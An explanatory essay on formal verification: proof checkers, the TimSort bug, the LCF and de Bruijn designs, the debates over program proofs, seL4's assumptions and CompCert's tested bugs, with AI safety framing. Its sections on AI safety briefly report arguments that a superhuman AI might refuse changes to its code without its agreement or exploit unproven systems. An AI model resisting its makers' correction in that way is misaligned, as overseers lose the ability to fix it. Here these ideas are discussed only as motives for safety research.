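# Can Fallible Designers Build AI Systems More Reliable Than Themselves? The Evidence from Formal Verification

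## Can something be more reliable than its makers?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program or a piece of hardware meets a precise description of what it must do, for every input the description covers. Computer scientists worked out the basic methods in the late 1960s, and engineers have since applied them to processors, compilers (the programs that translate source code into machine instructions) and the privileged core of an operating system. These engineers forget cases, mistype and misread each other's notes as other people do, yet some of their verified products seem to contain far fewer mistakes than ordinary software. Since the mid-2000s, writers on AI safety have drawn on this kind of work when asking whether fallible people could build a very capable AI system without a disastrous mistake in it.

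The case for "no" is that people who make mistakes while building will also make them while checking, and any tool they build to do the checking will have errors of its own. Adding reviewers helps less than it seems to. Suppose a program has 100 mistakes and each reviewer independently catches nine in ten. One reviewer leaves 10 and two leave 1. But reviewers tend to have similar training and blind spots, and if 5 of the 100 mistakes are of a kind they all miss, those 5 remain however many people read the code. In the 1970s, critics of program verification went further. They argued that real programs, like all complicated human artifacts, are imperfect, so a machine that checked them for correctness would go on rejecting them forever.

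A machine can be more reliable at a task than the person who designed it. An engineer who gets one long multiplication in fifty wrong can design a circuit that multiplies correctly billions of times a day. But if the engineer made a mistake in the design, the circuit will repeat it consistently. Reliability therefore depends heavily on whether designers can check their design with a method that doesn't miss the same errors they do.

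### Sorting a list

A program that sorts numbers should return 1, 2, 3 when given 3, 1, 2. A defect is a fault in the program's text that makes it behave wrongly on at least one input. For example, a loop might stop one place early, so that the last number never moves. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. The list 3, 2, 1 would expose the faulty loop. But testing cannot cover every case. Ten different numbers can arrive in 3,628,800 orders, and a list of one hundred 32-bit integers can take 2^3200 values, roughly 1 followed by 963 zeros. Testers therefore try a few inputs and hope the program behaves similarly on the rest.

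A proof can cover all of them, but it needs something definite to prove. This is the specification, a precise statement, in a formal language, of what a system must or must not do. For sorting, two conditions are enough. If the program receives a list *a* of length *n* and returns a list *b*, then *b*ᵢ ≤ *b*ᵢ₊₁ for every *i* from 1 to *n* − 1, and every value occurs in *b* exactly as often as in *a*. (Without the second condition, a program that always returned an empty list would pass.)

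The proof usually rests on an invariant, a statement that is true before a loop starts and stays true after every pass. One simple sorting method repeatedly finds the smallest remaining number and swaps it into the next free place. Its invariant is that after *k* passes, the first *k* places hold the *k* smallest numbers in order. This is trivially true when *k* is 0, and each pass extends it from *k* to *k* + 1, so the whole list is in order when *k* reaches *n*. Swapping never adds or loses a number, so the second condition also holds. This proves that the method works for every list, without testing any.

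People also make mistakes when they write such arguments on paper, so they write the important ones in a proof assistant. This is a program, such as Isabelle, Rocq or Lean, with a small core called the proof checker that mechanically accepts or rejects every step. The proof's conclusion still holds in the world only if the specification, the proof checker, any unproved code and tools, and the hardware are right. These make up the trusted base. For example, if a memory chip flips a bit, the sorting program can return a wrong result even though the proof about it is correct.

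Even sorting routines can need formal verification. TimSort, the routine that much of the world uses, is more intricate than the one above. Tim Peters designed it in 2002 for the programming language Python, and Java and Android later adopted it. De Gouw and de Boer estimate that it runs on billions of computers and phones. They had already verified two simpler Java sorting routines with KeY, a verification tool for Java programs. When they tried to verify TimSort, they could not finish the proof because the program had a bug.

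TimSort finds stretches of the list that are already in order, keeps a stack of their lengths, and merges neighbouring stretches. Its invariant is that each stretch waiting to be merged is longer than the next two combined, which limits how many can be waiting at once. Java's programmers used that limit to decide how much space to reserve. But the code checked the invariant only near the top of the stack. Some inputs could break it further down, leaving more stretches waiting than the program had room for and causing it to crash. CWI, the Dutch research institute behind the work, reported that this happened only on large inputs with a particular ordering, and that an earlier attempt to fix the error had been mistaken.

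De Gouw, Rot and colleagues (2015), in *OpenJDK's Java.utils.Collection.sort() Is Broken*, worked out when the crash occurs, wrote a corrected version that runs as fast, and proved with KeY that the crash is gone. The proof took more than two million steps of inference, far more than a person could reliably read through. The team had aimed to prove functional correctness, meaning that the output is the sorted input, but in that paper they proved only the absence of the bug. A proof's verified scope, meaning the code, configurations and properties it covers, is often narrower than the word "verified" suggests. In a longer account, *Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections*, the team judged that verifying real library code is possible and worthwhile, but they also described limits of the available tools. They also had to decide how to treat integers, which grow without bound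 in mathematics but wrap round to negative values in Java when they become too large.

### Three claims

Calling something more reliable than its makers may mean that it has fewer defects than their usual work, that they can justify high confidence in it before they depend on it, or that it does what people want. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for the others.

A lucky programmer may write a flawless sorting routine without any proof, but nobody would be justified in being sure of it. After years of use on an enormous number of machines, people were confident in TimSort even though it contained a defect. A routine may also satisfy its specification and still annoy its users. Software that sorts file names character by character puts "Item 10" before "Item 2", which is correct alphabetical order but hardly ever what people want.

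Chips supply costlier examples. Harvard Edge's *Week 13* (2024), a set of course notes on trusting designs that people no longer fully understand, distinguishes three well-known cases. Intel's Pentium processor of the 1990s got certain divisions wrong, so the hardware did not match its specification. The Meltdown and Spectre vulnerabilities arose in processors that worked as designed. These processors carried out instructions ahead of time and left traces from which one program could read another's secrets, a kind of leak the specification did not cover. The dispute over AMD's Bulldozer chip was about what the word "core" meant, and AMD settled a suit for false advertising. Trying to prove that the hardware met its specification would have exposed the Pentium's error but not the other two problems.

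The claim about confidence meets a separate difficulty, which is that proofs can be wrong. Gwern, in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, argues that since mathematical proofs are empirically unreliable, they put an upper bound on how sure anyone can be of a conclusion that rests on them. The reasoning is a matter of simple probability:

P(failure) = P(failure | proof sound) × P(proof sound) + P(failure | proof unsound) × P(proof unsound)

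Suppose a system has a one in a billion chance of failing if its proof is sound, and a one in ten chance if the proof is unsound. If the chance that the proof is unsound is one in a thousand, the total chance of failure is about one in ten thousand, nearly all of it from the possibility of a bad proof. This is a good reason to distrust very small probabilities that come from an argument only people have checked. It applies to machine-checked proofs only to the extent that proof checkers accept false proofs, which researchers can measure.

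### How many defects ordinary software has

The usual baseline for judging whether verified software has fewer defects is the number of defects per thousand lines of code. Across 109 software projects with published figures, the mean was 7.47 defects found after release per thousand lines, and the median was 4.3. The standard deviation, 7.99, was larger than the mean, which suggests that a minority of very bad projects raised the average. At the median rate, a 10,000-line program would ship with 43 defects that someone later finds.

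Error rates differed between open-source and closed-source projects and between Java and C, and were lower in large projects than in small and medium ones. The rate also depends on which modules are counted. In a Fortran program of about 90,000 lines that Basili and Perricone examined in 1984, modules of up to 50 lines had 16 errors per thousand lines, or 65 counting only modules with errors. The higher figure is partly due to arithmetic, since a single error in a 50-line module already amounts to 20 per thousand.

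A more basic objection is that defects per thousand lines is meaningless without data on usage. The software researcher Derek Jones argued this on a system-safety mailing list, in an exchange that Thomas (2021) quotes and answers in *Analysis of some Work Breakdown Structure projects*. Whatever the quality of its code, software will have no reported defects if nobody uses it and many if millions of people do. Thomas replied by pointing to datasets that record defects introduced and then repaired during development, where the number of customers matters much less. Jones's objection seems right about figures gathered after release. The range of roughly four to eight defects per thousand lines gives an order of magnitude for ordinary work, but a score near zero is weak evidence that a verified program is reliable unless people have also used it heavily or attacked it with some determination.

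### How the question entered AI safety writing

*Technical definitions of FAI*, a January 2005 post to the SL4 mailing list, proposed a mathematical definition of "Friendly AI", a term for AI built to have motives that are good for people. It defined friendliness as an invariant that one can prove a self-improving system obeys. As in the sorting loop, the invariant must hold after every step, but here each step is the system rewriting its own code. The post treated hardware faults as probabilities to keep small, and required that no single flipped bit be able to destroy the system. It addressed how to be confident that the invariant holds, but left open how to choose one that captures what people want.

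The best-known statement of this argument is in Yudkowsky (2008), *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, a chapter that had circulated as a draft since 2006. Yudkowsky was answering the worry that an AI able to change its own code might make a mistake and lose its original goals. He compared this to the problem facing engineers who must prove a chip valid when it may have 155 million transistors and cannot be patched afterwards. They rely on formal proof, in which ten billion steps are "just as reliable as a proof of ten steps". Yudkowsky noted that people cannot be trusted to check a proof that long, and that the automated provers of the time could not find one unaided. Instead, a person chooses the next intermediate result, a complex program generates a formal proof of it, and a simple program checks the steps. He suggested that an AI able both to choose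 the intermediate results and to prove them formally might keep its goals through a long series of changes to itself. He offered this as one possible way and did not work it out in detail.

People who repeat the chip example tend to leave out two qualifications from the same chapter. Yudkowsky distinguished technical failure, where the code does not work as its programmers expected, from philosophical failure, where they succeed in building the wrong thing. Verification addresses technical failure. He also explained why chip designers succeed. No general method can tell whether an arbitrary program multiplies correctly, but engineers pick designs they can understand. He warned of researchers who pile up working algorithms without any deep understanding of how the whole works. Developers of today's leading AI systems fit billions of parameters to data, so they start without the understandable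 designs that made the chips provable.

Later writers disagreed about how much to expect from proofs. *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), published by MIRI, where Yudkowsky worked, opens with an encryption scheme. Michael Rabin proved in 1979 that reading its messages without the key is as hard as factoring a very large number. The theorem is correct, and cryptographers called the scheme "provably secure". But the theorem does not cover an attacker who can get messages of his own choosing decrypted, and such an attacker can recover the secret factors.

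Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, took the opposite view. They argued that a malicious AI more capable than people will very likely find a vulnerability in any system without a proof of safety, so proof is the only dependable protection, and that AI will make proofs easy enough to produce routinely. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a division of labour in which people write the specification, an AI writes both the program and its proof, and a small proof checker accepts or rejects the result. The idea also attracted public money through the British research agency ARIA, for which Dalrymple (2023), in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, set out a programme to join mathematical proofs to scientific models of the world. ARIA moved that work into a broader area, Trust Everything, Everywhere, in August 2026.

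### When there is no second attempt

Ordinary software gets much of its reliability after release. Users run into defects, programmers repair them, and if the first repair is wrong, as it was with TimSort, somebody writes another. Yudkowsky argued that this stops working once an AI is more capable than its makers, because they can no longer change its code without its agreement and have to rely on the goals it already has. The worst faults are then those that appear only after development, because no earlier failure will have revealed them. Whether any AI will reach that point is disputed. If one does, its makers will need justified confidence in it beforehand, and a good record of repairing faults does little to provide that.

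Yudkowsky wrote that a species hoping to last must bring each risk to its survival down to nearly zero. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the total risk per year has to stay below about seven in ten million. He still thought "mere fallible humans" could succeed, provided they came to understand intelligence well enough to engineer it exactly.

Critics doubt that proof can supply this kind of assurance outside a computer. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that claims about physical systems are always estimates. It gives the example of a machine that synthesises DNA. An estimate that the machine will produce a dangerous pathogen one time in a hundred would be worth much less than a guarantee that it never will. A reader commenting on the essay adds that securing software against attack is much easier than showing that the software is no threat to anything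 else, because the second task requires first writing down all the ways the software's actions could harm the rest of the world.

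## How can a proof be more trustworthy than the person who wrote it?

Finding a proof is usually much harder than checking one. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 may take a while, but confirming that 83 and 97 work takes one multiplication, whether they came from a mathematician or a lucky guess. Similarly, writing a proof in a formal language may take years of work and some insight, but checking it only requires comparing each line with a short list of rules. The computer scientist John McCarthy argued in *Debug Proofs Instead of Programs* (1985) that being checkable by computer is part of what makes something a proof. He compared testing a program to confirming a theorem by trying it on a few numbers.

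A very small proof checker might have a single rule: from "if P, then Q" and "P", the author may write "Q". The author may also write premises, which are statements the proof takes for granted. Here is a short proof about a sorting program:

1. If the input is empty, the loop never runs. (premise)
2. If the loop never runs, the output is empty. (premise)
3. The input is empty. (premise)
4. The loop never runs. (rule, from lines 1 and 3)
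5. The output is empty. (rule, from lines 2 and 4)

At line 4 the checker compares line 3 with the words between "if" and the comma in line 1. They match, so it allows the rest of line 1 as a new line. Line 5 passes in the same way, and the checker accepts the proof. Now suppose a tired author submits this:

1. If the input is empty, the output is empty. (premise)
2. The output is empty. (premise)
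3. The input is empty. (rule, from lines 1 and 2)

The checker compares "the output is empty" with "the input is empty", finds that they differ, and rejects line 3. Line 3 is true for a correct sorting program, since only an empty list sorts to an empty list, but it doesn't follow by the rule. Mistakes in reasoning therefore waste the author's time but don't produce false theorems. The checker doesn't catch false premises, however, so it would accept the first proof even if the loop did run on an empty input.

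### A small core that creates every theorem

People find long proofs with the help of large search programs that have bugs. Robin Milner found a way to use such programs without trusting them, partly because he was short of computer memory. In 1972 his proof assistant at Stanford, LCF, stored every proof in full. Dozens of researchers shared the machine it ran on, which could address little more than one megabyte, and the proofs soon filled the memory. For the next version, Edinburgh LCF, Milner decided to keep the theorems and discard the proofs. In *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, Paulson (2022) quotes a comparison of this approach to a lecturer at a small blackboard who erases the beginning of a proof to make room for the end.

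With the proofs gone, Milner needed another guarantee that every recorded theorem had once had one. He got it from the type system of ML, the programming language in which users extended LCF. A type is a category of values, such as whole numbers or text, and ML refuses to run a program that uses a value of one type where another belongs. Milner added a type for theorems, called *thm*, and arranged it as follows:

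- The core of the proof assistant defines *thm* and hides how its values are built.
- It supplies the axioms of the logic as ready-made values of type *thm*.
- It supplies each inference rule as a function. The function for the rule above takes two theorems. If one has the form "if P, then Q" and the other is P, it returns Q as a new theorem. Otherwise it fails.
- All other code can call these functions but has no other means of making a theorem.

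Users can then write any program to search for proofs. *Extensibility and LCF* notes that such a program can take apart theorems and build formulas arbitrarily, because only the primitive rules create theorems. If a bug makes the program apply a rule to the wrong lines of a proof, the rule fails and produces no theorem. If there are, say, 100,000 lines of search code and a core of 2,000 lines, a sceptic has to trust only the core and the programming language that protects it. The preface to the 1979 account of Edinburgh LCF, which Paulson (2012) reproduces in *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle*, also counted the saved memory as an important practical gain, because large proofs "tended to clog up the working space". Isabelle still uses this design, as Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel explain in *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL*.

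### Keeping the proof for someone else to check

The drawback of Milner's design is that it leaves a sceptic with no proof to examine. Other proof assistants keep the whole proof so that a separate, small program can check it again. This requirement is called the de Bruijn criterion, after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn.

A person using such a system writes a script of fairly high-level instructions, such as "simplify, then argue by induction". The proof assistant carries these out and records every application of a rule in a long, low-level proof object. An independent checker ignores the script and reads only the proof object, confirming that each step follows the rules and that the last line is the claimed theorem. Rocq works this way. Paulson finds this attractive because someone who completely distrusts the supplier of a proof can write the checker. That person then has to trust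 only their own program and the logic itself. However, proof objects can take up a lot of memory. Paulson says it is still not difficult to run out on his 32-gigabyte machine, and Rocq's users have many tricks for keeping proof objects small.

The designs are compatible, and Isabelle can also export proofs to a small external checker. A second checker helps most when different people write it in a different programming language, since they are less likely to repeat a mistake made in the first. Both checkers can still share a mistake if the two teams work from the same faulty description of the logic, just as reviewers can share blind spots. Proof checkers have occasionally accepted false statements, so a careful estimate of the probability of this happening is small but above zero.

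### A bound on the chance of failure

Suppose engineers deliver a system with a machine-checked proof that it meets its specification. Let *M* be the event that the system misbehaves, meaning that it does something its users did not want. Consider three other events:

- *S*: the specification is wrong, so that it permits something the users did not want.
- *C*: the proof checker has accepted a false proof.
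- *E*: an assumption about the environment fails. Here the environment includes the hardware and any code or tools that the proof takes for granted.

If none of these happens, the proof is valid and its assumptions hold, so the system meets its specification, and the specification permits only acceptable behaviour. The system therefore cannot misbehave. Put the other way round, *M* requires at least one of *S*, *C* and *E*, which gives

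P(*M*) ≤ P(*S* or *C* or *E*) ≤ P(*S*) + P(*C*) + P(*E*)

The last step holds whether or not the events are independent, because it may count overlapping cases more than once. The formula doesn't include the proof writer's competence. A careless writer will have more proofs rejected, but won't make the delivered system less reliable unless they also wrote the specification badly or accidentally triggered a flaw in the checker.

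Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a wrong specification is 2%, of a false proof 0.1%, and of a failed assumption 1%. The chance that the system misbehaves is then at most 3.1%. By comparison, 10,000 lines of unverified code would contain 10 defects on average at a rate of one per thousand lines, which is better than the median of 4.3 for published projects. If each line independently has a one in a thousand chance of a defect, the chance that the program has none is about 1 in 22,000.

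Comparing 3.1% directly with near-certainty would be unfair, because many defects never cause trouble. If each of the 10 defects has a 1% chance of causing trouble while the system is in use, the chance that at least one does is about 9.6%. The unverified program also needs the right specification and a well-behaved environment, so its total risk is at most 12.6%. On these figures, the proof replaces a 9.6% risk from the code with a 0.1% risk from the checker and leaves the other risks unchanged.

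| Invented case | Specification | Checker | Environment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 0.1% | 1% | 3.1% |
| Perfect checker | 2% | 0% | 1% | 3.0% |
| Perfect checker and environment | 2% | 0% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Specification risk halved | 1% | 0.1% | 1% | 2.1% |

Better proofs cannot bring the total risk below the risk of a wrong specification. In this example, halving that risk helps ten times as much as making the checker perfect. Paulson also considers wrong definitions and theorem statements the most important remaining worry, particularly when people formalise a real-world problem. He says researchers in computer security have often formalised protocols in dubious ways that favour the result they wanted.

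### Connecting the code to the specification

The specification term is easier to keep small if people have to judge only a short statement, but a short statement is usually much more abstract than the code. Engineers connect the two by refinement, which means proving that the abstract description allows every behaviour of the more detailed system. For example, a specification for sorting people by surname might allow two people called Jones to appear in either order. A program that sorts by surname and always keeps the Joneses in their original order refines this specification, because it only ever produces an order that the specification allows.

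Refinements can form a chain:

behaviours of the code ⊆ behaviours of the design ⊆ behaviours of the specification

To prove one link, engineers define how a detailed state, such as certain bytes in memory, represents an abstract one, such as a list of names. They then prove that this correspondence holds at the start and that every step of the detailed system either matches a permitted step of the abstract one or leaves the abstract state unchanged. The correspondence is an invariant, like the one in the sorting loop. Once the chain is complete, people can concentrate on reading the specification at the top, because a mistake in the design would have made some part of the proof fail.

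Refinement preserves properties that forbid particular behaviours, but it does not in general preserve secrecy. For example, if a specification allows a program to display any digit, a program that always displays the last digit of a user's PIN is a valid refinement. Engineers who need secrecy must therefore also prove that the choices left open by the specification do not depend on secret data.

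A proof about source code also leaves open whether the compiler translates that code correctly into machine instructions. One solution is to prove the compiler correct for every source program. Another is translation validation, which checks each output of an unproved compiler. A separate tool compares the source program with the machine instructions and looks for a proof that the instructions refine the source. If it finds one, the engineers can use the output even if the compiler has bugs elsewhere. If it doesn't, they have to change the code or the compiler settings, even though the translation may be correct but too hard for the tool to prove.

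The developers of seL4, a microkernel with machine-checked proofs, use this method. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, users no longer need to trust the compiler or the linker, the tool that joins compiled pieces into one program, on the processor types the method covers. They have to trust the validation tools instead. The developers acknowledge that two of these, the automatic solvers Z3 and SONOLAR, offer less assurance than Isabelle.

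### The objection that nobody reads the proofs

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979), the best-known attack on program verification, argued that mathematicians believe a theorem after colleagues have heard the argument, referees have read it, and others have restated, generalised and used it without running into contradictions, not just because somebody has written down a proof. Even then they make mistakes. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. In another case, an American and a Japanese group of topologists announced contradictory results, exchanged proofs, and could not find an error in either proof. A third group's proof eventually supported the Americans.

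The critics said that proofs about programs get none of this attention because they are long, shallow and extremely dull. They wrote of a typical one that "nobody is ever going to read it," so people would have to accept such proofs on blind faith or not at all.

They also argued that what people want from a program is informal, so the step to a formal specification must be informal as well. Real specifications are also long and peculiar. The payroll of the French national railway, for example, needed more than 3,000 rates of pay. And since changing one line can wreck a program, they saw no reason to expect a proof to survive the constant changes made to working software. They thought engineers should aim for reliability and give up on perfection.

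The journal printed replies six months later as *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). Leslie Lamport of SRI International wrote that a theorem either follows from its axioms or does not, and that nobody should settle the matter by a general election. He likened a program without an argument for its correctness to a conjecture. W. D. Maurer of George Washington University compared program verifiers to compilers. Nobody reads the machine code that a compiler produces either, yet people trust the compiler. Maurer also pointed out that when software changes, an unmodified subroutine keeps its proof. A main program with *n* subroutines needs *n* + 1 separate proofs, and a small change usually affects only a few of them.

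Maurer conceded that nobody can prove that a specification is what users wanted, only that a program meets it. He added that, in practice, specifications usually contain more faults than programs do. A verified program might post a customer a cheque for $0.00 because its specification didn't rule that out. He said he could prove a two-page cheque-writing program correct for about $10,000, but admitted that this was not worth the money.

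The claim that people must read a proof before they can trust it looks weak now. People read proofs to catch errors in reasoning, and a small checker does this more dependably than a reader whose attention drifts. The verified compilers and operating-system kernels of the following decades also disproved the critics' prediction that a verifier would never accept real programs. People still need to read and argue about the logic, the checker and, above all, the specification. Paulson wants proof scripts to be legible for a related reason. A knowledgeable reader can spot a wrong definition when the steps of a proof do not follow the reasoning they expect.

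The objection about specifications has held up better. One correspondent, Joshua Turner of the insurer Penn Mutual, argued that a machine-readable specification is itself a program of about the same size, with the usual programming errors, so a verifier can show only that two encodings agree. In their response, the critics asked why anyone should write the program if the specification is more reliable. For sorting, the program is still needed because the two conditions, though much shorter than the code, do not tell a computer how to sort. Turner is largely right about a payroll with 3,000 rates. A second encoding can still expose a mistake that occurs in only one of them, but it is not much easier for people to judge than the program itself. So verification should help most where a short description captures what a complicated program must do.

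The critics also complained, fairly for 1979, that there was no objective evidence that proving programs correct was as effective as casual testing, only testimonials from people who wrote such proofs for a living.

### The objection that no proof covers a physical machine

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that program verification involved a confusion. According to the abstract of his article *Program verification*, algorithms suit deductive proof because they are logical structures, but programs do not, because they are causal models of those structures. A completely reliable method of guaranteeing how programs perform was therefore "not even a theoretical possibility". A running computer is a physical thing, and people learn about physical things through observation, which never gives certainty.

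In *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and seven colleagues called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and blamed the editors for printing it. They said that Fetzer had invented the goal of an absolute guarantee and then attacked it, while technical papers had carefully stated the limits of verification. Fetzer replied that he was attacking views that prominent computer scientists had published. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but applies only to abstract objects, from relative verification, which applies to physical systems but is never conclusive.

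His main target was Tony Hoare, who had written in 1969 that all the consequences of running a program can in principle be deduced from its text. The mathematical logician Jon Barwise quoted that passage in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). A reader, Richard Dudley of MIT, wrote in to say that Hoare had referred to executing the program "in any given environment" and that Barwise had left those four words out. Barwise apologised but thought that the restored words were ambiguous in the same way as the rest of the debate. An environment can be an actual computer in a room or a mathematical description of one, and only the description permits a proof.

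Barwise thought people on both sides kept confusing a model with the thing it models. In his view, proofs about programs are applied mathematics, like calculations about bridges or orbits, and their usefulness depends on how well the model fits reality. He thought the fit was unusually good for computers, because people design them to behave like their models. He was much less confident about modelling everything around the computer. To show that a whole system does its job, engineers need a model of its surroundings and its users, including what the users believe and want. Compared with that, he wrote, modelling the solar system is "a piece of cake". He attributed many reported bugs to situations nobody had anticipated.

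Fetzer showed that P(*E*) in the bound is never zero, but not that it is large. His later statements were milder than the title of his article, *Program verification: the very idea*, might suggest. In an online discussion, he said that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics. Few people in the field would disagree with the argument in his summary of the debate (Fetzer, 1990) that formal assessment alone is good enough for a Nintendo game but not for radiation therapy, where people must also test the machine.

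### The fine print

Thirty years later, when many large verified systems existed, Murray and van Oorschot (2018) returned to what a proof about software assures in *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*. Murray had himself helped to prove security properties of seL4. They distinguish a proof, which is a deductive argument about a model, from the claim that "this system is secure", which is about the world and rests on observation. The "row-hammer" attack shows the difference. By repeatedly reading some memory cells, an attacker can flip bits in neighbouring cells. Proofs that assume a cell changes only when a program writes to it remain mathematically valid, but their conclusions no longer hold on the affected machines.

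On this account, a proof is valuable mainly because it limits what an auditor has to doubt to the proof's assumptions. The auditor can ignore thousands of lines of code and examine those assumptions instead. This reduces the work, but even experts find it difficult to identify and understand the assumptions. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week of work to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to give two lectures on it. Other people tend not to try, and in February 2018 Google listed over 8,300 pages that mentioned seL4 together with words such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although the project's website explained why the proofs don't guarantee this.

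A proof can also depend on an unstated assumption about something its model leaves out. In November 2012, Murray and others finished a proof that seL4 prevents certain flows of information between programs it is supposed to isolate. They warned that the proof could miss a channel through some part of the processor that the kernel never reads. Within a month of that warning, Anna Lyons found one on the processor type for which they had verified the kernel. The kernel failed to clear a small piece of processor state when it switched between programs, so one program could conceivably have used that state to signal to another. The team then used further proofs over a more detailed model of the processor to look for other state of the same kind. Murray and van Oorschot consider this kind of structured exploration a benefit of proofs in its own right, one that even an unfinished proof can provide.

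Murray and van Oorschot paid particular attention to side effects, their term for changes people make to a system in order to prove something about it. The seL4 proof about information flow requires users to turn off devices' ability to interrupt running programs, a severe restriction for many of them. In 2018 two cryptographers analysed WireGuard, a protocol for private network connections, after adding a message so that standard proof techniques would apply. Their proof was about the altered protocol, and outsiders could not easily tell whether the added message stopped a real attack or only made the proof easier. Changes made for a proof may stop attacks, do nothing useful, or introduce weaknesses that the proof's model cannot represent. Murray and van Oorschot found almost no research on how often each happens.

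Murray and van Oorschot were also sceptical about attaching probabilities to such assurances. Without a great deal of data, they wrote, any figures are "necessarily fraught". This applies to the three-term bound, which is more useful for showing where the remaining risk lies than for calculating a total. The bound also works badly in the common situation where an engineer knows that one assumption on a long list is false. P(*E*) is then 1 and the formula gives no assurance, even though nearly all of the verified code may work exactly as before. They expected a large proof to keep some of its value, but did not know whether anyone could even begin to measure how much.

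## Do verified compilers have fewer bugs?

Compilers translate source code into machine instructions, and most also optimise the program, rewriting it to run faster. For example, a compiler may calculate 2 × 3 during translation so that the finished program doesn't have to do it on every run. A mistake in the compiler can cause miscompilation, turning a correct program into a faulty one without any warning.

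Compilers are a good test of formal verification because researchers can compile the same programs with verified and ordinary compilers and compare the results. Most of these comparisons have used CompCert, a verified C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues at Inria, a French research institute, first released in 2008.

### What CompCert's theorem covers

CompCert comes with a proof, written in Rocq, that its translations preserve a program's meaning. According to the CompCert manual, if the compiler turns a source program *S* into code *C* without reporting an error, the observable behaviour of *C* "improves on" one of the behaviours that *S* allows. For a source program with no undefined behaviour, this amounts to

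behaviours of *C* ⊆ behaviours of *S*

Observable behaviour means the program's input and output, its use of variables marked "volatile" (which C programs often use to communicate with hardware), and whether and how it ends. It doesn't include running time or memory use. Undefined behaviour is the C standard's term for errors, such as reading past the end of an array, after which the standard allows anything to happen. The theorem guarantees little about programs that make such errors. It also allows the compiler to reject programs, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it.

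The proved part of CompCert works in 15 passes, with eight intermediate languages between C and assembly language, a readable form of machine instructions. Early passes simplify C's expressions and loops. Later ones optimise the program, decide which values to keep in the processor's registers (its few, very fast storage places) and choose instructions. The developers gave each language a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what its programs may do. They then proved, for each pass and every possible input program, that the output does only what the input allows. To cover an expression such as *a* + *b*, they assume that the pass translates *a* and *b* correctly and show that it combines them correctly. For the choice of registers they used a form of translation validation, in which a proved checker accepts or rejects the proposals of an unproved program. Together, the 15 proofs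 form a refinement chain from C to assembly, but other stages come before and after it:

| Stage | What happens | Proved? |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | An external program inserts shared files and expands abbreviations | No |
| Parsing | CompCert works out the grammatical structure of the text | Mostly |
| Elaboration | CompCert adds types and simplifies the program | No, apart from a final type check |
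| Compilation | 15 passes translate C to assembly | Yes |
| Printing | CompCert expands some compound instructions and writes out the assembly as text | No |
| Assembling and linking | External programs produce the executable file | No |

According to the manual, the proof covers about 90% of the compiler's algorithms, including every optimisation. Some of the other stages, such as preprocessing, have no mathematical specification, so nobody can state a theorem about their correctness.

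Engineers who prove something about a C program can in principle compile it with CompCert and keep the guarantee, but only if both proofs give C the same meaning. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) quotes Gernot Heiser, the lead designer of seL4, on why his team preferred to check the output of an ordinary compiler. They could not be certain that CompCert's proof, which uses a different logic from theirs, made the same assumptions about C.

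### Random programs and eleven compilers

The main evidence on whether verified compilers have fewer bugs comes from *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Yang, Chen and colleagues at the University of Utah spent three years testing compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Each program ends by printing a checksum, a number computed from the final values of its variables. The team compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the checksums. If one compiler's version printed a different number from the others, that compiler was probably wrong.

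This method works only for programs with one correct output. Csmith therefore had to avoid all 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the 1999 C standard, as well as any dependence on 52 choices that the standard leaves to the compiler, such as the order in which a function's arguments are evaluated. The comparison would also fail if most of the compilers made the same mistake, but the team never saw even two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. They thought this was because most bugs are in code that works on a compiler's intermediate languages, which differ a lot between compilers.

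"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" tested five commercial compilers, five open-source ones and CompCert, and reported more than 325 bugs. Of these, 79 were in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two leading open-source compilers. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs their highest priority, which is reserved for bugs that should block a release. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others, and the commercial ones did both within a few hours of testing. Two of the miscompilation bugs in GCC and nine of those in LLVM appeared even with optimisation turned off.

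To measure how often GCC and LLVM miscompiled programs, the team compiled a million random programs with 11 versions of GCC and 10 of LLVM. Depending on the version, GCC miscompiled between 54 and 426 programs per million, and LLVM between 2 and about 75,000. Both compilers generally improved over time, partly because their developers fixed the bugs that Csmith found.

### The function that CompCert got wrong

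CompCert did not get through the tests unharmed. Version 1.6 for PowerPC processors miscompiled this function:

```
int bar (unsigned x) {
  return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

In C, the expression `1 && x` tests whether 1 and *x* are both non-zero. Its value is a signed integer, 1 if they are and 0 if not, even though *x* itself is unsigned (it can't be negative). Since −1 is less than both 0 and 1, the function should always return 1. CompCert's version returned 0, the result of an unsigned comparison. The 32 bits that represent −1 as a signed number represent 4,294,967,295 as an unsigned one, which is greater than 1.

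Yang and colleagues found six bugs of this kind, all in the unproved front end, which reads C and applies its type conversion rules. The front end produced an incorrect program, which the proved passes then translated correctly.

Two more bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor. To reserve memory for a function, CompCert produced an instruction to move a pointer by −44,432 bytes. The instruction stores this number in 16 bits, which can hold only −32,768 to 32,767. The description omitted that limit, so the proof succeeded anyway. The assembler rejected the instruction, so no faulty program resulted. An assembler that kept only the lowest 16 bits would have moved the pointer by +21,104 bytes.

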